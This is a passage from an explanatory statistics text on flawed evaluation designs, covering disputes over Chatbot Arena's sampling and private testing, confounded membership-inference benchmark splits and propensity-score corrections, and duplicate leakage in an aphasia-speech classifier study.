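Arena replied that it samples the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience, and that its published policy describes how. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) adds that new models get extra battles so that their scores settle quickly. Both 34% peaks fit this explanation. OpenAI's came from GPT-4.5, one day after the release date in the model's name, and Google's came from an unreleased model listed as "enigma".

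Arena also disputed several of the paper's figures. It objected to the claim that open-source models received only 8.8% of the data, because this left out models such as Llama, which have public weights but more restrictive licences. Arena put the share for all open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other open-weight models, or 38.6% in total, so much of the disagreement was about the definition of "open".

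Another dispute concerned private testing. Providers can test unreleased variants of a model on the site under code names, and Singh and colleagues found 27 such variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. A provider that publishes only the best-scoring variant benefits from luck. Arena answered that any provider may test several variants and that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The policy LMSYS (2024) published describes anonymous tests of unreleased models but doesn't mention testing many variants at once. Arena promised to state this explicitly.

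Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes each, adds about 11 points to the score. For the same case, a formula in Singh and colleagues' appendix gives about 18. Arena dismissed a figure of over 100 points because it came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. As Arena pointed out, the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a provider that publishes only the higher score biases its published score upward. A balance check can't detect this bias, because the provider chooses after the votes are in, and the site may have assigned prompts to every variant at random. New votes gradually remove the bias. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has since September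 2025 marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until they have enough votes cast after their release.

### Unequal counts need a plan

The chi-square goodness-of-fit test compares the number of units in each group with the number planned. Google's model appeared in 52 of the 152 battles on 31 January. If the site had planned to use 40 models equally often, the model should have appeared in about 8, and 52 would be clear evidence of a fault. If the plan gave it a third of all battles, it should have appeared in about 51, so 52 would be very close to the plan.

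Arena has not published a plan precise enough for an outsider to calculate how many battles each model should have had, which a chi-square test of the counts would require. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, describes a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience". It gives extra sampling of new or leading models as an example. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Another version, apparently later, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules but drops the example of new and leading models.

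Unequal rates can even make a leaderboard more accurate. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's founders, proposed choosing each pair of models with a probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $v$ is the estimated variance of its win rate. This is the amount by which one more vote would shrink the margin of error. With equal variances, the site would choose a pair with 100 votes about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000. Singh and colleagues recommend this rule and write that they have seen no evidence that the site uses it.

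This rule and Arena's preference for new models both change sampling rates over time, so a model gets many battles when it is new and fewer later. This can do harm because the mix of prompts has also changed. Singh and colleagues found that English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025.

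It is uncertain how much the share of prompts in English fell. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues say that the share in other languages rose from 23.9% to 43.5% over the same period, which implies a smaller decline. Their data after August 2024 also come only from battles involving Cohere's models, which represent all prompts only if the site chose models without regard to language. But LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a similar share for mid-2025, with slightly more than half of the prompts in English.

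### Two copies of one model, 68 points apart

Suppose a company enters two copies of a model, X and Y, under different names, and both face only one opponent, R. Each copy beats R on 70% of English prompts and 30% of Russian ones. English prompts make up 80% of all prompts in the first period and 50% in the second. X is new in the first period and Y in the second, and each gets most of the battles while it is new.

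| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Battles in the first period | 900 | 100 |
| Battles in the second period | 100 | 900 |
| English prompts | 770 | 530 |
| Russian prompts | 230 | 470 |
| Wins against R | 608 | 512 |

X wins 60.8% of its battles and Y wins 51.2%. From these votes alone, the Bradley-Terry model rates X about 76 points above R and Y about 8 points above R. X and Y are identical models, but the 68-point difference between them is more than four times the standard error, so the leaderboard would show X as clearly better.

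A count check would not detect the problem, because each copy has 1,000 battles. A chi-square test on prompt language gives a statistic of about 127, while a random split would give 1 on average. Within each period, the same test gives 0, because both copies receive 80% English prompts in the first period and 50% in the second. The site always chose the models at random. The confounding arises only when the leaderboard pools votes from periods with different sampling rates and different prompts.

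LMSYS faced a possible case of this in 2023. OpenAI had replaced one version of GPT-4 with another on 27 June, so all the votes on the old version came before those on the new one. When LMSYS separated the two versions, the old one scored 1,201 and the new one 1,152. It listed three possible explanations: a change in users and their prompts, the old version's lack of battles against newer models, and a real preference for the old version.

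LMSYS then brought back the old version and compared it directly with the new one. After 1,000 new votes, the old version was still doing well, which suggests that users did prefer it. GPT-3.5 had a similar version change, but its score rose slightly, from 1,106 to 1,112. If a change in the prompts had lowered the scores of all newer versions, it should have lowered that one too. Running two models at the same time solves the problem because they receive prompts from the same mix.

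### Weights and retired models

Arena writes in its 2026 policy that it reweights the votes so that scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. Whether this removes the gap between X and Y depends on how Arena calculates the weights. When LMArena introduced the code that now produces the leaderboard, it described the reweighting as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly. Weights based on the total number of battles would leave the gap unchanged, because X and Y have the same total.

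Weighting each vote by the inverse of the copy's probability of selection at the time of the battle would work. In the first period, X had a 90% chance of being the copy that faced R, so each of its votes gets a weight of 1/0.9. In the second, it had a 10% chance, so each vote gets a weight of 10. X's 900 early battles then count as 1,000, and so do its 100 late ones. Its weighted win rate is 56%, the average of 62% in the first period and 50% in the second. Y's is also 56%.

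No such weights exist for a model that the site retired before the prompts changed, because its probability of selection in the second period was zero (a failure of common support). Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four models and two types of task. One type was much more common in the first 1,000 battles, and the other was much more common in the next 1,000. When they retired one model halfway through, the final ranking of all four changed, because that model's old results still affected its opponents' scores.

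The simulation used invented win rates, some of them extreme. For example, one model beat another 90% of the time on the first type of task but only 20% on the second. The simulation therefore shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted the real one. If an analyst knows each prompt's language, estimating separate scores for each language is a better remedy for this particular drift, although a retired model may have too few votes in languages that became common later.

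### One battle can affect the next

Since May 2025, a visitor has been able to continue a conversation after voting. The site then draws a new pair of models and gives both the winning answer as context. LMArena found that about 30% of votes came from second or later rounds. Google's Gemini models did worse in those rounds than in the first, but the decline was smaller if the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model.

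This is interference, since the result of one battle depends on which models the site chose for the previous battle. It also means the sampling rates can affect the ranking in another way. If a provider's models often appear and win, they write more of the context for later battles, which may help the provider's other models.

Arena found a similar advantage in 2026. In March it began turning 10% of its ordinary chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboard since 12 May. Models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from their own provider, and the model on the left also had an advantage. To remove both effects, Arena now estimates them together with the scores.

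A balance check would not have revealed the first effect, because if the site picks both models at random, each model receives the same mix of earlier conversations. But popular providers wrote more of those conversations, so the same mix helps some models more than others. The new battles also include longer, harder prompts and more coding, so the mix of prompts on the leaderboard changed again in 2026.

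### Prompts that come back

Many of the prompts on Chatbot Arena are repeats, although LMSYS presented the site's supply of new prompts as a remedy for exposure, a serious problem for fixed benchmarks. Singh and colleagues analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Including prompts with nearly the same meaning raised the figure to 9%.

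A provider that serves its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model. A provider whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Sampling rates therefore also determine how much Arena data each provider can collect for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

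A balance check can't show which models trained on the repeated prompts, just as it couldn't detect the help-forum questions in the support-chatbot example.

Exact repeats alone probably have a modest effect. Suppose that 7.3% of a model's battles use prompts it has trained on, and that this training raises its chance of winning them from 50% to 80%. Its overall win rate would rise to 52.2%, which would raise its rating by about 15 points. Since no provider saw every prompt, the real gain from exact repeats would be smaller.

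### Training on Arena data

A model could gain more by learning what Arena users generally ask and which answers they like. To test this, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model on three mixtures of data, with the same amount of training each time. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mixture, and the rest was Cohere's usual training data.

They then tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check for general improvement.

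| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the MMLU score did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and may reflect overfitting. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model instead of human voters, so the experiment is not reliable evidence about scores on the live site.

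Singh and colleagues defend their choice of test by citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard scores and the site's rankings. But that correlation comes from existing models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations. Such a model might, for instance, learn a style that GPT-4o favours more than people do. Submitting all three models to the live site would have shown whether their Arena-Hard results matched people's preferences.

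The MMLU result is also weak evidence of overfitting. Training on conversations can make a chatbot more useful without teaching it more facts, so a multiple-choice knowledge test might not measure a real improvement. Still, with 500 prompts the standard error of each win rate is only about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment is good evidence that access to Arena data can help a model on prompts like the Arena's, but not that the gain would be as large in human votes.

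### What outsiders can test

In 2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, from 1 July. The 2026 policy mentions only releasing "a fraction of the data". Arena has also released the full history of its published scores, but these don't show which prompts each model received. In November 2026, Bakshi and colleagues were still using a log of 1.8 million votes that ends in August 2024 and two much smaller datasets, the more recent of which ends in July 2025.

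The log is enough to check balance over the site's first 16 months. An analyst could test whether language is independent of the pair of models, and set the test's threshold by shuffling the pairs among battles on the same day. If the languages are balanced within days but not over the whole log, the cause is the one in the example of X and Y. An imbalance within days would mean that the site either considered language when choosing the models or later removed votes unevenly.

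Other covariates need more care. LMArena reports a fall in the share of prompts that test instruction-following, which it attributes largely to its switch to a stricter labelling model. If an analyst used these labels to compare the prompts sent to an older and a newer language model, the check could fail even if both had received the same kinds of prompts. Relabelling all the prompts with one model would avoid this.

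Publishing more data could increase exposure, which is why LMSYS said it shared only 20% of the votes in 2024. But checking the balance of languages doesn't require the prompts. Most of the public battle data that Singh and colleagues used contain no prompts or answers, only the names of the models, the winner, and tags for language and type of task. A similar log for 2026, with the date and sampling probabilities added, would let outsiders check the counts and the mix of languages without giving providers more text to train on.

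## Membership-inference datasets: splits exposed by a classifier that never saw the model

AI companies rarely say whether they trained a model on a particular prompt, article or book. Membership inference means trying to work this out from the model's behaviour. Authors could use it to show that a company had trained on their books, and evaluators could use it to look for test questions in the training data. To test a method, researchers need texts known to be in the training data (members) and texts known not to be (non-members). The test is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike. In 2024, researchers showed that the groups in eight published datasets differed so much that simple classifiers could tell them apart without any access to the model being tested.

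### Guessing membership from probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, given the words before it. Training raises these probabilities for the texts in the training data, so the simplest membership score is the average log-probability of a text's words. But a predictable text also scores highly, even if the model never trained on it. The Min-K% method therefore averages only the least probable words, such as the lowest 20%, because a text outside the training data usually contains a few words with very low probabilities. Other methods compare the model with a second one, or adjust for how much a standard compression program can shrink the text.

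Methods count texts as members if they score above some threshold, whichever score they use. AUC summarises a method over all thresholds and is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. Many researchers also report the share of members that a method finds at a fixed false-positive rate. With 1,000 non-members and a rate of 5%, they set the threshold so that 50 non-members exceed it, and count the members above it. Guessing would find 5% of the members. Low false-positive rates matter because non-members may be far more common than members. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 books and a company trained on 100 of them. A 5% false-positive rate produces 495 false accusations, so even if the method finds all 100 real cases, about five in six of its accusations are wrong.

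With a small model, researchers can train on a random half of a collection and use the other half as non-members. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so they have usually assembled the two groups after training. They take members from a source that the developer probably used, such as Wikipedia, and non-members from similar texts that appeared after the developer finished collecting data. This splits the texts by date, like the support-chatbot company's split.

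### Beating the published methods without a model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried three kinds of blind classifier on eight such datasets. The first extracts the dates mentioned in a text and predicts "member" if they all fall before a cut-off. The second, a bag-of-words classifier, uses the words in a text but ignores their order. It learns from 80% of the texts and is tested on the rest. The third finds short strings that are common in members and rare in non-members, and predicts "member" for any held-out text that contains one. The propensity-score test that Miao and colleagues ran on Adobe's data uses the same idea, but with browser and age instead of words.

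On every dataset, a blind classifier scored higher than the best published method:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
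| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. The date rule alone found 52.3% of the members, more than the best published method, and the bag-of-words classifier found nearly all of them.

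A shorter time gap reduces the problem but does not remove it. One dataset compares papers posted in February 2023 on arXiv, a site where scientists share their work, with papers posted in March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a string from the template of a computer-vision conference with a March deadline. Words that suggested a February paper were weaker clues, and the blind classifier found only 2.7% of members.

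BookMIA is also flawed because its members are books that GPT-3 is known to have memorised, so a method that detects memorisation would do well on them even if the texts in the two groups were perfectly matched. When Das and colleagues made sure that no author's books appeared in both the classifier's training and test sets, the blind AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. That is lower than the published method's 0.880, but still far above the 0.5 that a random split would give.

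Das and colleagues say that the published methods perform "worse than chance", meaning worse than a guess based on the text alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples of both groups, while a method such as Min-K% needs none. But the date rule for WikiMIA needed none either, and it still did better than the published methods. Three of the eight margins are under one percentage point, which is too small to establish which approach is better.

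If a classifier that never saw the model can predict membership from the text, a high score on the dataset is not evidence that a method detects training. The method may still detect some, but the dataset cannot distinguish that from recognising dates and topics. Beating the blind classifier would not be enough evidence either, because Das and colleagues did not try to build the best possible one. A published method could score higher just by recognising dates better.

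### Matched on average, different in the tails

LAION-MI was an attempt to prevent this problem. LAION is a large collection of captioned web images used to train image generators. The members come from LAION, and the non-members from a sister collection with captions in other languages. The dataset's creators discarded non-member images below LAION's quality threshold and machine-translated the captions into English. They then trained a classifier on the captions and kept a subset in which it had trouble telling the groups apart. A plot of the two groups showed a close match.

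Das and colleagues looked for characters that were more common in one group. A non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space but has a different code, appeared in 0.30% of member captions and in none of the non-member captions. A Russian letter that looks like an "o" appeared in 0.23% of member captions and 0.03% of non-member captions. People who write captions for websites sometimes leave such characters in, but the translation program hardly ever produced them. The blind classifier combined many strings of up to five characters and identified 8.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

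A check based on averages can easily miss this. Suppose a classifier identifies 8.9% of members with 1% false positives and guesses on the rest. Its AUC is 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from a random split. At that false-positive rate, a membership-inference method that exploited the same characters would appear to find members at almost nine times the rate of guessing. A dataset meant for testing methods at low false-positive rates therefore needs a balance check at those rates too.

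The Gutenberg dataset consists of old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Members were added to the library by February 2019 and non-members later, but the dataset's creators kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910 so that both groups would come from the same period. The library had changed the notice at the front of each book, though, such as by ending links to the web version in ".html" instead of ".htm". Using only the first 1,000 characters of each book, a blind classifier identified 55.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate. When Das and colleagues ignored the formatting and used the text of the books, they still identified 16.6%. This is slightly below the best published method, but it means that removing the notices would not have made the split random.

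### Blind checks before use

Das and colleagues recommend abandoning such datasets and using models whose developers set aside a random sample. For example, the Pile, a public collection of text, has an official test set. DataComp-LM, a project that compares ways of choosing training data, draws its smaller pools of text at random from a much larger one. Developers usually filter a pool before training on it, which makes the members differ from the rest of the collection. Applying exactly the same filter to the non-members corrects this.

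Newer datasets often repeated the old mistakes. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) ran blind classifiers on nine text or image datasets, and on six of them the classifiers separated members from non-members with an AUC above 0.95. For images, simple measurements of texture and shape separated the two groups almost perfectly in all four versions of VL-MIA, a dataset whose non-members include AI-generated images.

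LAION-MI was the only dataset that Emelyanov and colleagues considered mostly unaffected. Their classifier, which examined the images, found 1.11% of the members at 1% false positives, where guessing would find 1%. This doesn't contradict Das and colleagues, who found a difference between members and non-members in the captions. Using the dataset for a method that reads both images and captions requires checking both.

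By 2026, some researchers were running blind checks on their own splits before their experiments. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal routing records reveal what a company fine-tuned it on. Tan and colleagues shuffled each source collection into members and non-members, then ran four text-only classifiers on each of the 12 resulting splits. The 48 AUCs ranged from 0.482 to 0.533, which Tan and colleagues regard as close to chance.

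The upper figure, an AUC of 0.533, is at least three standard deviations above 0.5. The smaller splits had 1,500 texts in each group, which gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.01 by chance. If all the splits were sound, 48 independent checks would produce a value that extreme less than a tenth of the time. A permutation test could show whether the difference was real. Even if it was, it is far too small to explain the main results, in which the routing-based method found over 90% of members at a 1% false-positive rate on one of the models.

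In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) list a blind check as one of four conditions for trusting an audit of a model's training data. Six of their own comparisons failed the check because the members and non-members came from different collections. They then split a single collection at random into two groups of 700 texts and trained the models further on one group, and these comparisons passed.

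A random split is not always possible. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect whether a finished model was trained on a given table. They ran the same procedure on a second model that was trained on none of the tables, and counted only the improvement over it. For one target model, the AUC was 0.99, compared with 0.69 for the second model. The 0.69 must come from differences between the tables. For another target model, the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56, so an AUC slightly above 0.5 was no evidence of training.

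This comparison is more demanding than a simple text classifier because it uses the same kind of model output as the method under test. But the excess of 0.30 cannot be attributed to training alone, because the two models have different designs and the target may respond more strongly to the differences between the tables.

### Inclusion in training as a treatment

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairing the measurement instead of replacing the data. It treats membership inference as a causal question. The unit is a text, the treatment is including it in the training data, and the outcome is its membership score. Each text has two potential scores, $Y(1)$ if the developer trains on it and $Y(0)$ if not, but a researcher sees only one of them. The researcher can therefore hope to estimate only the average of $Y(1)-Y(0)$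 over many texts.

The best experiment would be to toss a coin for each text, train a new model with or without that text depending on the result, and record the score. This is a randomised trial because nothing about the text affects whether it is included. It needs a separate training run for every text, which is infeasible for a large model.

An experiment that takes less compute trains a single model, using a coin toss to decide whether to include each of, say, 1,000 texts. There is still no confounding, but including one text changes the model that scores every other text, so the experiment has interference. Even and colleagues prove that this interference does little harm if training is stable, meaning roughly that swapping one training text changes the model's errors only slightly. In a simulation with a simple regression model, both experiments gave an AUC of 0.561. The proof is less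 reassuring for large neural networks, because this kind of stability does not hold for them in general.

Most studies of large language models use neither experiment. Instead, the researcher collects known members and non-members after the developer has finished the model. This adds confounding to the interference. In the same simulation, drawing the non-members from a different population raised the AUC to 0.669, although the model memorized its training data no better.

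### Reweighting the non-members

To remove the confounding, Even and colleagues use inverse-propensity weighting. Let $\bar Y_M$ be the average score of the $m$ members. Non-member $j$ has a score $Y_j$ and a propensity score $e_j$, here the probability that a text with its content is a member. With the sum running over all non-members, the estimated effect of training is

$$\bar Y_M - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} w_j Y_j, \qquad \text{where } w_j = \frac{e_j}{1-e_j}.$$

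One version in the paper's appendix divides the sum by the number of non-members, which is correct only if the groups are the same size. Diaz and Kelly use the same weight, $w_j$, to adjust for a non-random split. The weights are calculated from propensity scores, which come from the same blind classifier that detects a bad split.

Suppose the support-chatbot company has trained a model on its questions from January and February and uses those from March and April as non-members. A membership score between 0 and 1 averages 0.60 for English non-members and 0.30 for German ones, because the model predicts English better. Training on a question raises its score by 0.05.

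| | Members | Non-members | Propensity score | Weight of each non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German questions | 20, average 0.35 | 80, average 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| English questions | 180, average 0.65 | 120, average 0.60 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The members average 0.62 and the non-members 0.48. The raw difference of 0.14 is almost three times the true effect of training. Weighting counts the 80 German non-members as 20 and the 120 English ones as 180, which matches the mix among the members. The non-members' weighted average is 0.57, so the difference is 0.05, which is the true effect.

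The same weights can correct an AUC. The researcher computes the false-positive rate at each threshold from the weighted non-members and leaves the true-positive rate unchanged.

### How close the correction comes

Even and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They trained an image classifier on images of which 90% were clean and 10% had added noise, and reversed those proportions for the non-members. The model made more errors on noisy images, so the raw AUC was 0.72. Weighting reduced it to 0.63, close to the 0.65 they obtained with non-members from the same mixture as the members. The appendix gives 0.75 before weighting and 0.66 after. Both figures are 0.03 higher than those above, so the 0.02 gap between 0.63 and 0.65 means little.

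They also fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small language model, on a random half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. With the other half as non-members, the AUC was about 0.6. With titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, it rose above 0.95, which would suggest that the model had memorised almost everything. Weighting brought the AUC back to about 0.6.

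The propensity scores in these experiments were estimates, and errors in them can leave some of the bias in place. In the simulation with the regression model, weights based on the true scores reduced the AUC from 0.669 to 0.562, almost exactly the right value. Weights that Even and colleagues estimated with logistic regression reduced it only to 0.595, removing about two-thirds of the bias. The simulated items had 2,500 covariates each, which makes propensity scores hard to estimate.

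Even and colleagues also tested a larger language model, Pythia-12b, for which no correct answer was available for comparison. They used six collections of known members and non-members, and they trace the differences between the two groups to deduplication, the removal of texts that largely repeat others. In three collections, including arXiv papers and GitHub code, the raw AUC was far too high, and weighting removed most of the apparent signal. They interpret this as a sign that the model remembers little about individual texts, in line with earlier work. The evidence for GitHub is thin because the collection has only 268 non-members, and setting aside 80% of the data to train the classifier left about 54 of them in each test.

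### When dates separate the groups

Weighting works only with common support, which here means that the non-members include counterparts for every kind of member. If the support-chatbot company uses the month as a covariate, the propensity score is 1 for every member and 0 for every non-member, so every non-member has a weight of 0. The formula then subtracts nothing from the members' average and gives the effect of training as 0.62 instead of 0.05.

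Weighted comparisons also become imprecise when a classifier separates members from non-members almost perfectly. On WikiMIA, a blind classifier labelled 94.7% of members as "member" but only 5% of non-members. With 1,000 texts in each group, about 50 non-members would have to stand in for 947 members, with an average weight of 19. Even in the best case, the weighted comparison would be about as precise as an unweighted one with 56 non-members. A single unusual text among the 50 could change the result noticeably. The margin of error in Even and colleagues' theorem likewise grows in inverse proportion to the smallest chance that any member had of being a non-member.

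Even and colleagues restrict the estimated propensity scores for the Pythia models to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid very large weights. This caps the weights at 99 but doesn't supply the missing counterparts. If a classifier gives every non-member the minimum score, they all have the same weight, and rescaling the weights to the correct total restores the uncorrected comparison.

Another option is to describe the texts more coarsely. For the press-statement titles, the classifier used only words that appeared in at least 13% of titles, compared with 1% for the texts in the Pythia-12b experiment. Using fewer covariates leaves more overlap between the groups but may omit a difference that affects the membership score. In the company's example, leaving out the month is harmless only if questions in the same language would get the same scores in any month. The random half of the Biden titles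 allowed Even and colleagues to confirm their choice, but someone auditing a finished model usually has no random half.

Even and colleagues give an estimator that learns from the non-members how a text's content affects its score, then predicts what each member would have scored if the model hadn't been trained on it. They also give an estimator that combines prediction with weighting and is correct if either the predictions or the propensity scores are. Both methods still need common support, because predicting the score of a kind of text that never appears among the non-members is extrapolation.

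Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, divide the members into those with counterparts among the non-members and those without. The data can show how the first group would have scored without training, but not the second. In the dataset that compares all earlier arXiv papers with those of March 2023, Das and colleagues identified 10.6% of the members, with no false positives, by picking out papers that cited nothing from 2022 or later. These members have no counterparts among the March papers. If a method has a 1% false-positive rate on the kinds of paper that do have counterparts, its rate over all kinds of member could be anywhere from 0.9% to 11.5%.

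When members and non-members differ, an auditor can either settle for a cautious estimate or extrapolate. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026), a follow-up to the causal paper by several of the same researchers, takes the cautious approach and uses propensity scores to calculate a lower bound on how much a model reveals about its training data. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this bound became looser as the two groups differed more, and was often close to zero. Such a bound is safe but uninformative, since a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of leakage.

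Yang and colleagues learn how content affects the scores of non-members, then use that relationship to predict how the members would have scored if the model had not been trained on them. To estimate the error in these predictions, they order the non-members by how closely they resemble the members, fit the relationship at one end, and test it at the other, where they know the true scores. They repeat this over different distances, extrapolate the error to the distance between members and non-members, and subtract it from the result.

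One test used GPT-2, an older language model, fine-tuned on arXiv papers from February 2023, with papers from February 2026 as non-members. Two versions of the method gave lower bounds on leakage of 1.37 and 1.39, where 0 means no leakage. Using non-members from the same population as the training papers gave 1.49. In a test with heavily altered photographs, matched non-members gave 0.76, one version of the method gave 0.42, and the uncorrected comparison gave 1.51.

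These corrected bounds are conservative, but the method assumes that errors among the non-members predict the error in the part of the data that has no non-members. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee under assumptions that anyone could realistically verify. They also advise reporting the larger of the two versions' bounds, which is more likely to overstate the leakage than reporting the bound from a version chosen in advance.

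## Speech transcripts: a random split with the same text on both sides

Most of the membership-inference datasets were misleading because their two groups contained different kinds of text. A test set can also mislead when the training and test data contain the same kinds of text, if some texts appear in both. This happens when someone randomly splits a dataset that contains duplicates. A model can then answer part of the test by recalling its training data.

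*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) documents such a case. The researchers disabled parts of language models to see whether the models would write like people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. To judge the output, they trained a classifier to sort texts into five classes: speech by people without aphasia (the controls), three classes of aphasic speech, and machine gibberish. Of their 2,843 texts, 2,584 were transcripts from AphasiaBank, a database of recorded speech. The speakers told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

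The transcripts included 561 texts that appeared twice, nearly all of them about sandwiches. The copies were usually two files of the same recording. The researchers trained the classifier 20 times, each time on a new random split. They used 70% of the texts for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for the test. In each run, 146 to 170 of the 569 test texts had an identical copy in the training set.

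### The chance that a copy is in training

Suppose a shuffle sends a fraction $f$ of the files to the test set and the rest to training, and that a text has $k$ copies. If one copy is in the test set, each of the other $k-1$ is also there with probability of about $f$. The chance that all of them are is $f^{k-1}$, so

$$P(\text{at least one copy in training}) = 1 - f^{\,k-1}.$$

With a random 20% test set, a transcript in the test set has an 80% chance of also appearing in the training set if there are two copies of it, and a 96% chance if there are three. A smaller test set raises the chance, to 90% for two copies with a 10% test set.

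The aphasia study randomly put 70% of files in training, 20% in the test set and 10% in a set used to decide when to stop training, so a test file's copy had a 70% chance of being in training. Each of the 561 repeated texts appeared in two files, making 1,122 files. We would expect 1,122 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 157 test files to have a copy in training, which is in the middle of the range the researchers found.

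The formula also applies to units that are related but not identical, such as several scans of one patient. If a patient has 13 scans and one is in a 20% test set, the chance that none of the other 12 is in training is about one in 240 million.

### Why every balance check passes

The repeated files make up 39% of the data, and a shuffle makes them about 39% of each group too. The groups also have similar shares of long texts, sandwich texts and older speakers. Their sizes are as planned, and their class proportions match because the researchers stratified the split. A blind classifier can't do better than guessing, because even if it has learned that one copy of a text is in the training group, it can't use that to predict where the shuffle put the other copy.

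Statisticians often assume that data are independent and identically distributed. Units are identically distributed if they all come from the same population. They are independent if knowing one doesn't help us predict another once we know the population. A balance check tests only for identical distributions. It compares the two groups as wholes, so it can't detect that a particular test text is a copy of a training text.

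Random assignment makes the test score correct on average only if the model was finished before the split. Here each shuffle also determines which texts the classifier is trained on, and so which test texts are already in its training data.

### How much of the drop comes from the copies

The classifier's accuracy was 0.886 on all the held-out texts and 0.833 on those that occurred only once in the data. The macro-averaged F1 fell from 0.813 to 0.783. (F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and macro-averaging gives every class equal weight.)

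The accuracy difference of 5.3 percentage points is not all due to leakage, because unrepeated texts may be harder for other reasons. Subtracting the published counts for unrepeated texts from those for all texts gives the results for the repeated ones:

| Class | Repeated files | Correct | Unrepeated files | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 920 | 98.6% | 397 | 97.0% |
| Conduction or anomic aphasia | 134 | 86.6% | 603 | 74.8% |
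| Broca's aphasia | 38 | 86.8% | 359 | 81.1% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 13 | 92.3% | 79 | 38.0% |
| Machine gibberish | 0 | – | 255 | 99.6% |
| All | 1,105 | 96.7% | 1,693 | 83.3% |

Most repeated files are control speech, which the classifier nearly always recognises. Weighting its accuracy on each class's unrepeated texts by that class's share of the whole dataset gives an overall accuracy of 0.872. The class mix therefore explains 3.9 of the 5.3 points, leaving 1.4 that it does not explain.

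The remaining 1.4 points look more like leakage, because the classifier did better on repeated texts in every class of human speech. The difference is largest for Wernicke's aphasia, although the 13 repeated files there contain only seven different texts. Some of the difference could still arise because the unrepeated texts are harder. Almost all the repeated texts are about sandwiches, while most of the unrepeated ones are Cinderella stories. Nearly half of the Cinderella transcripts are too long for the classifier's text encoder, which reads only the beginning.

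A better comparison would use the 20 splits to measure the classifier's accuracy on the same text with and without a copy in training, which would hold difficulty constant. In each run, about 67 of the repeated files in the test set had no copy in training, and chance alone decided which ones.

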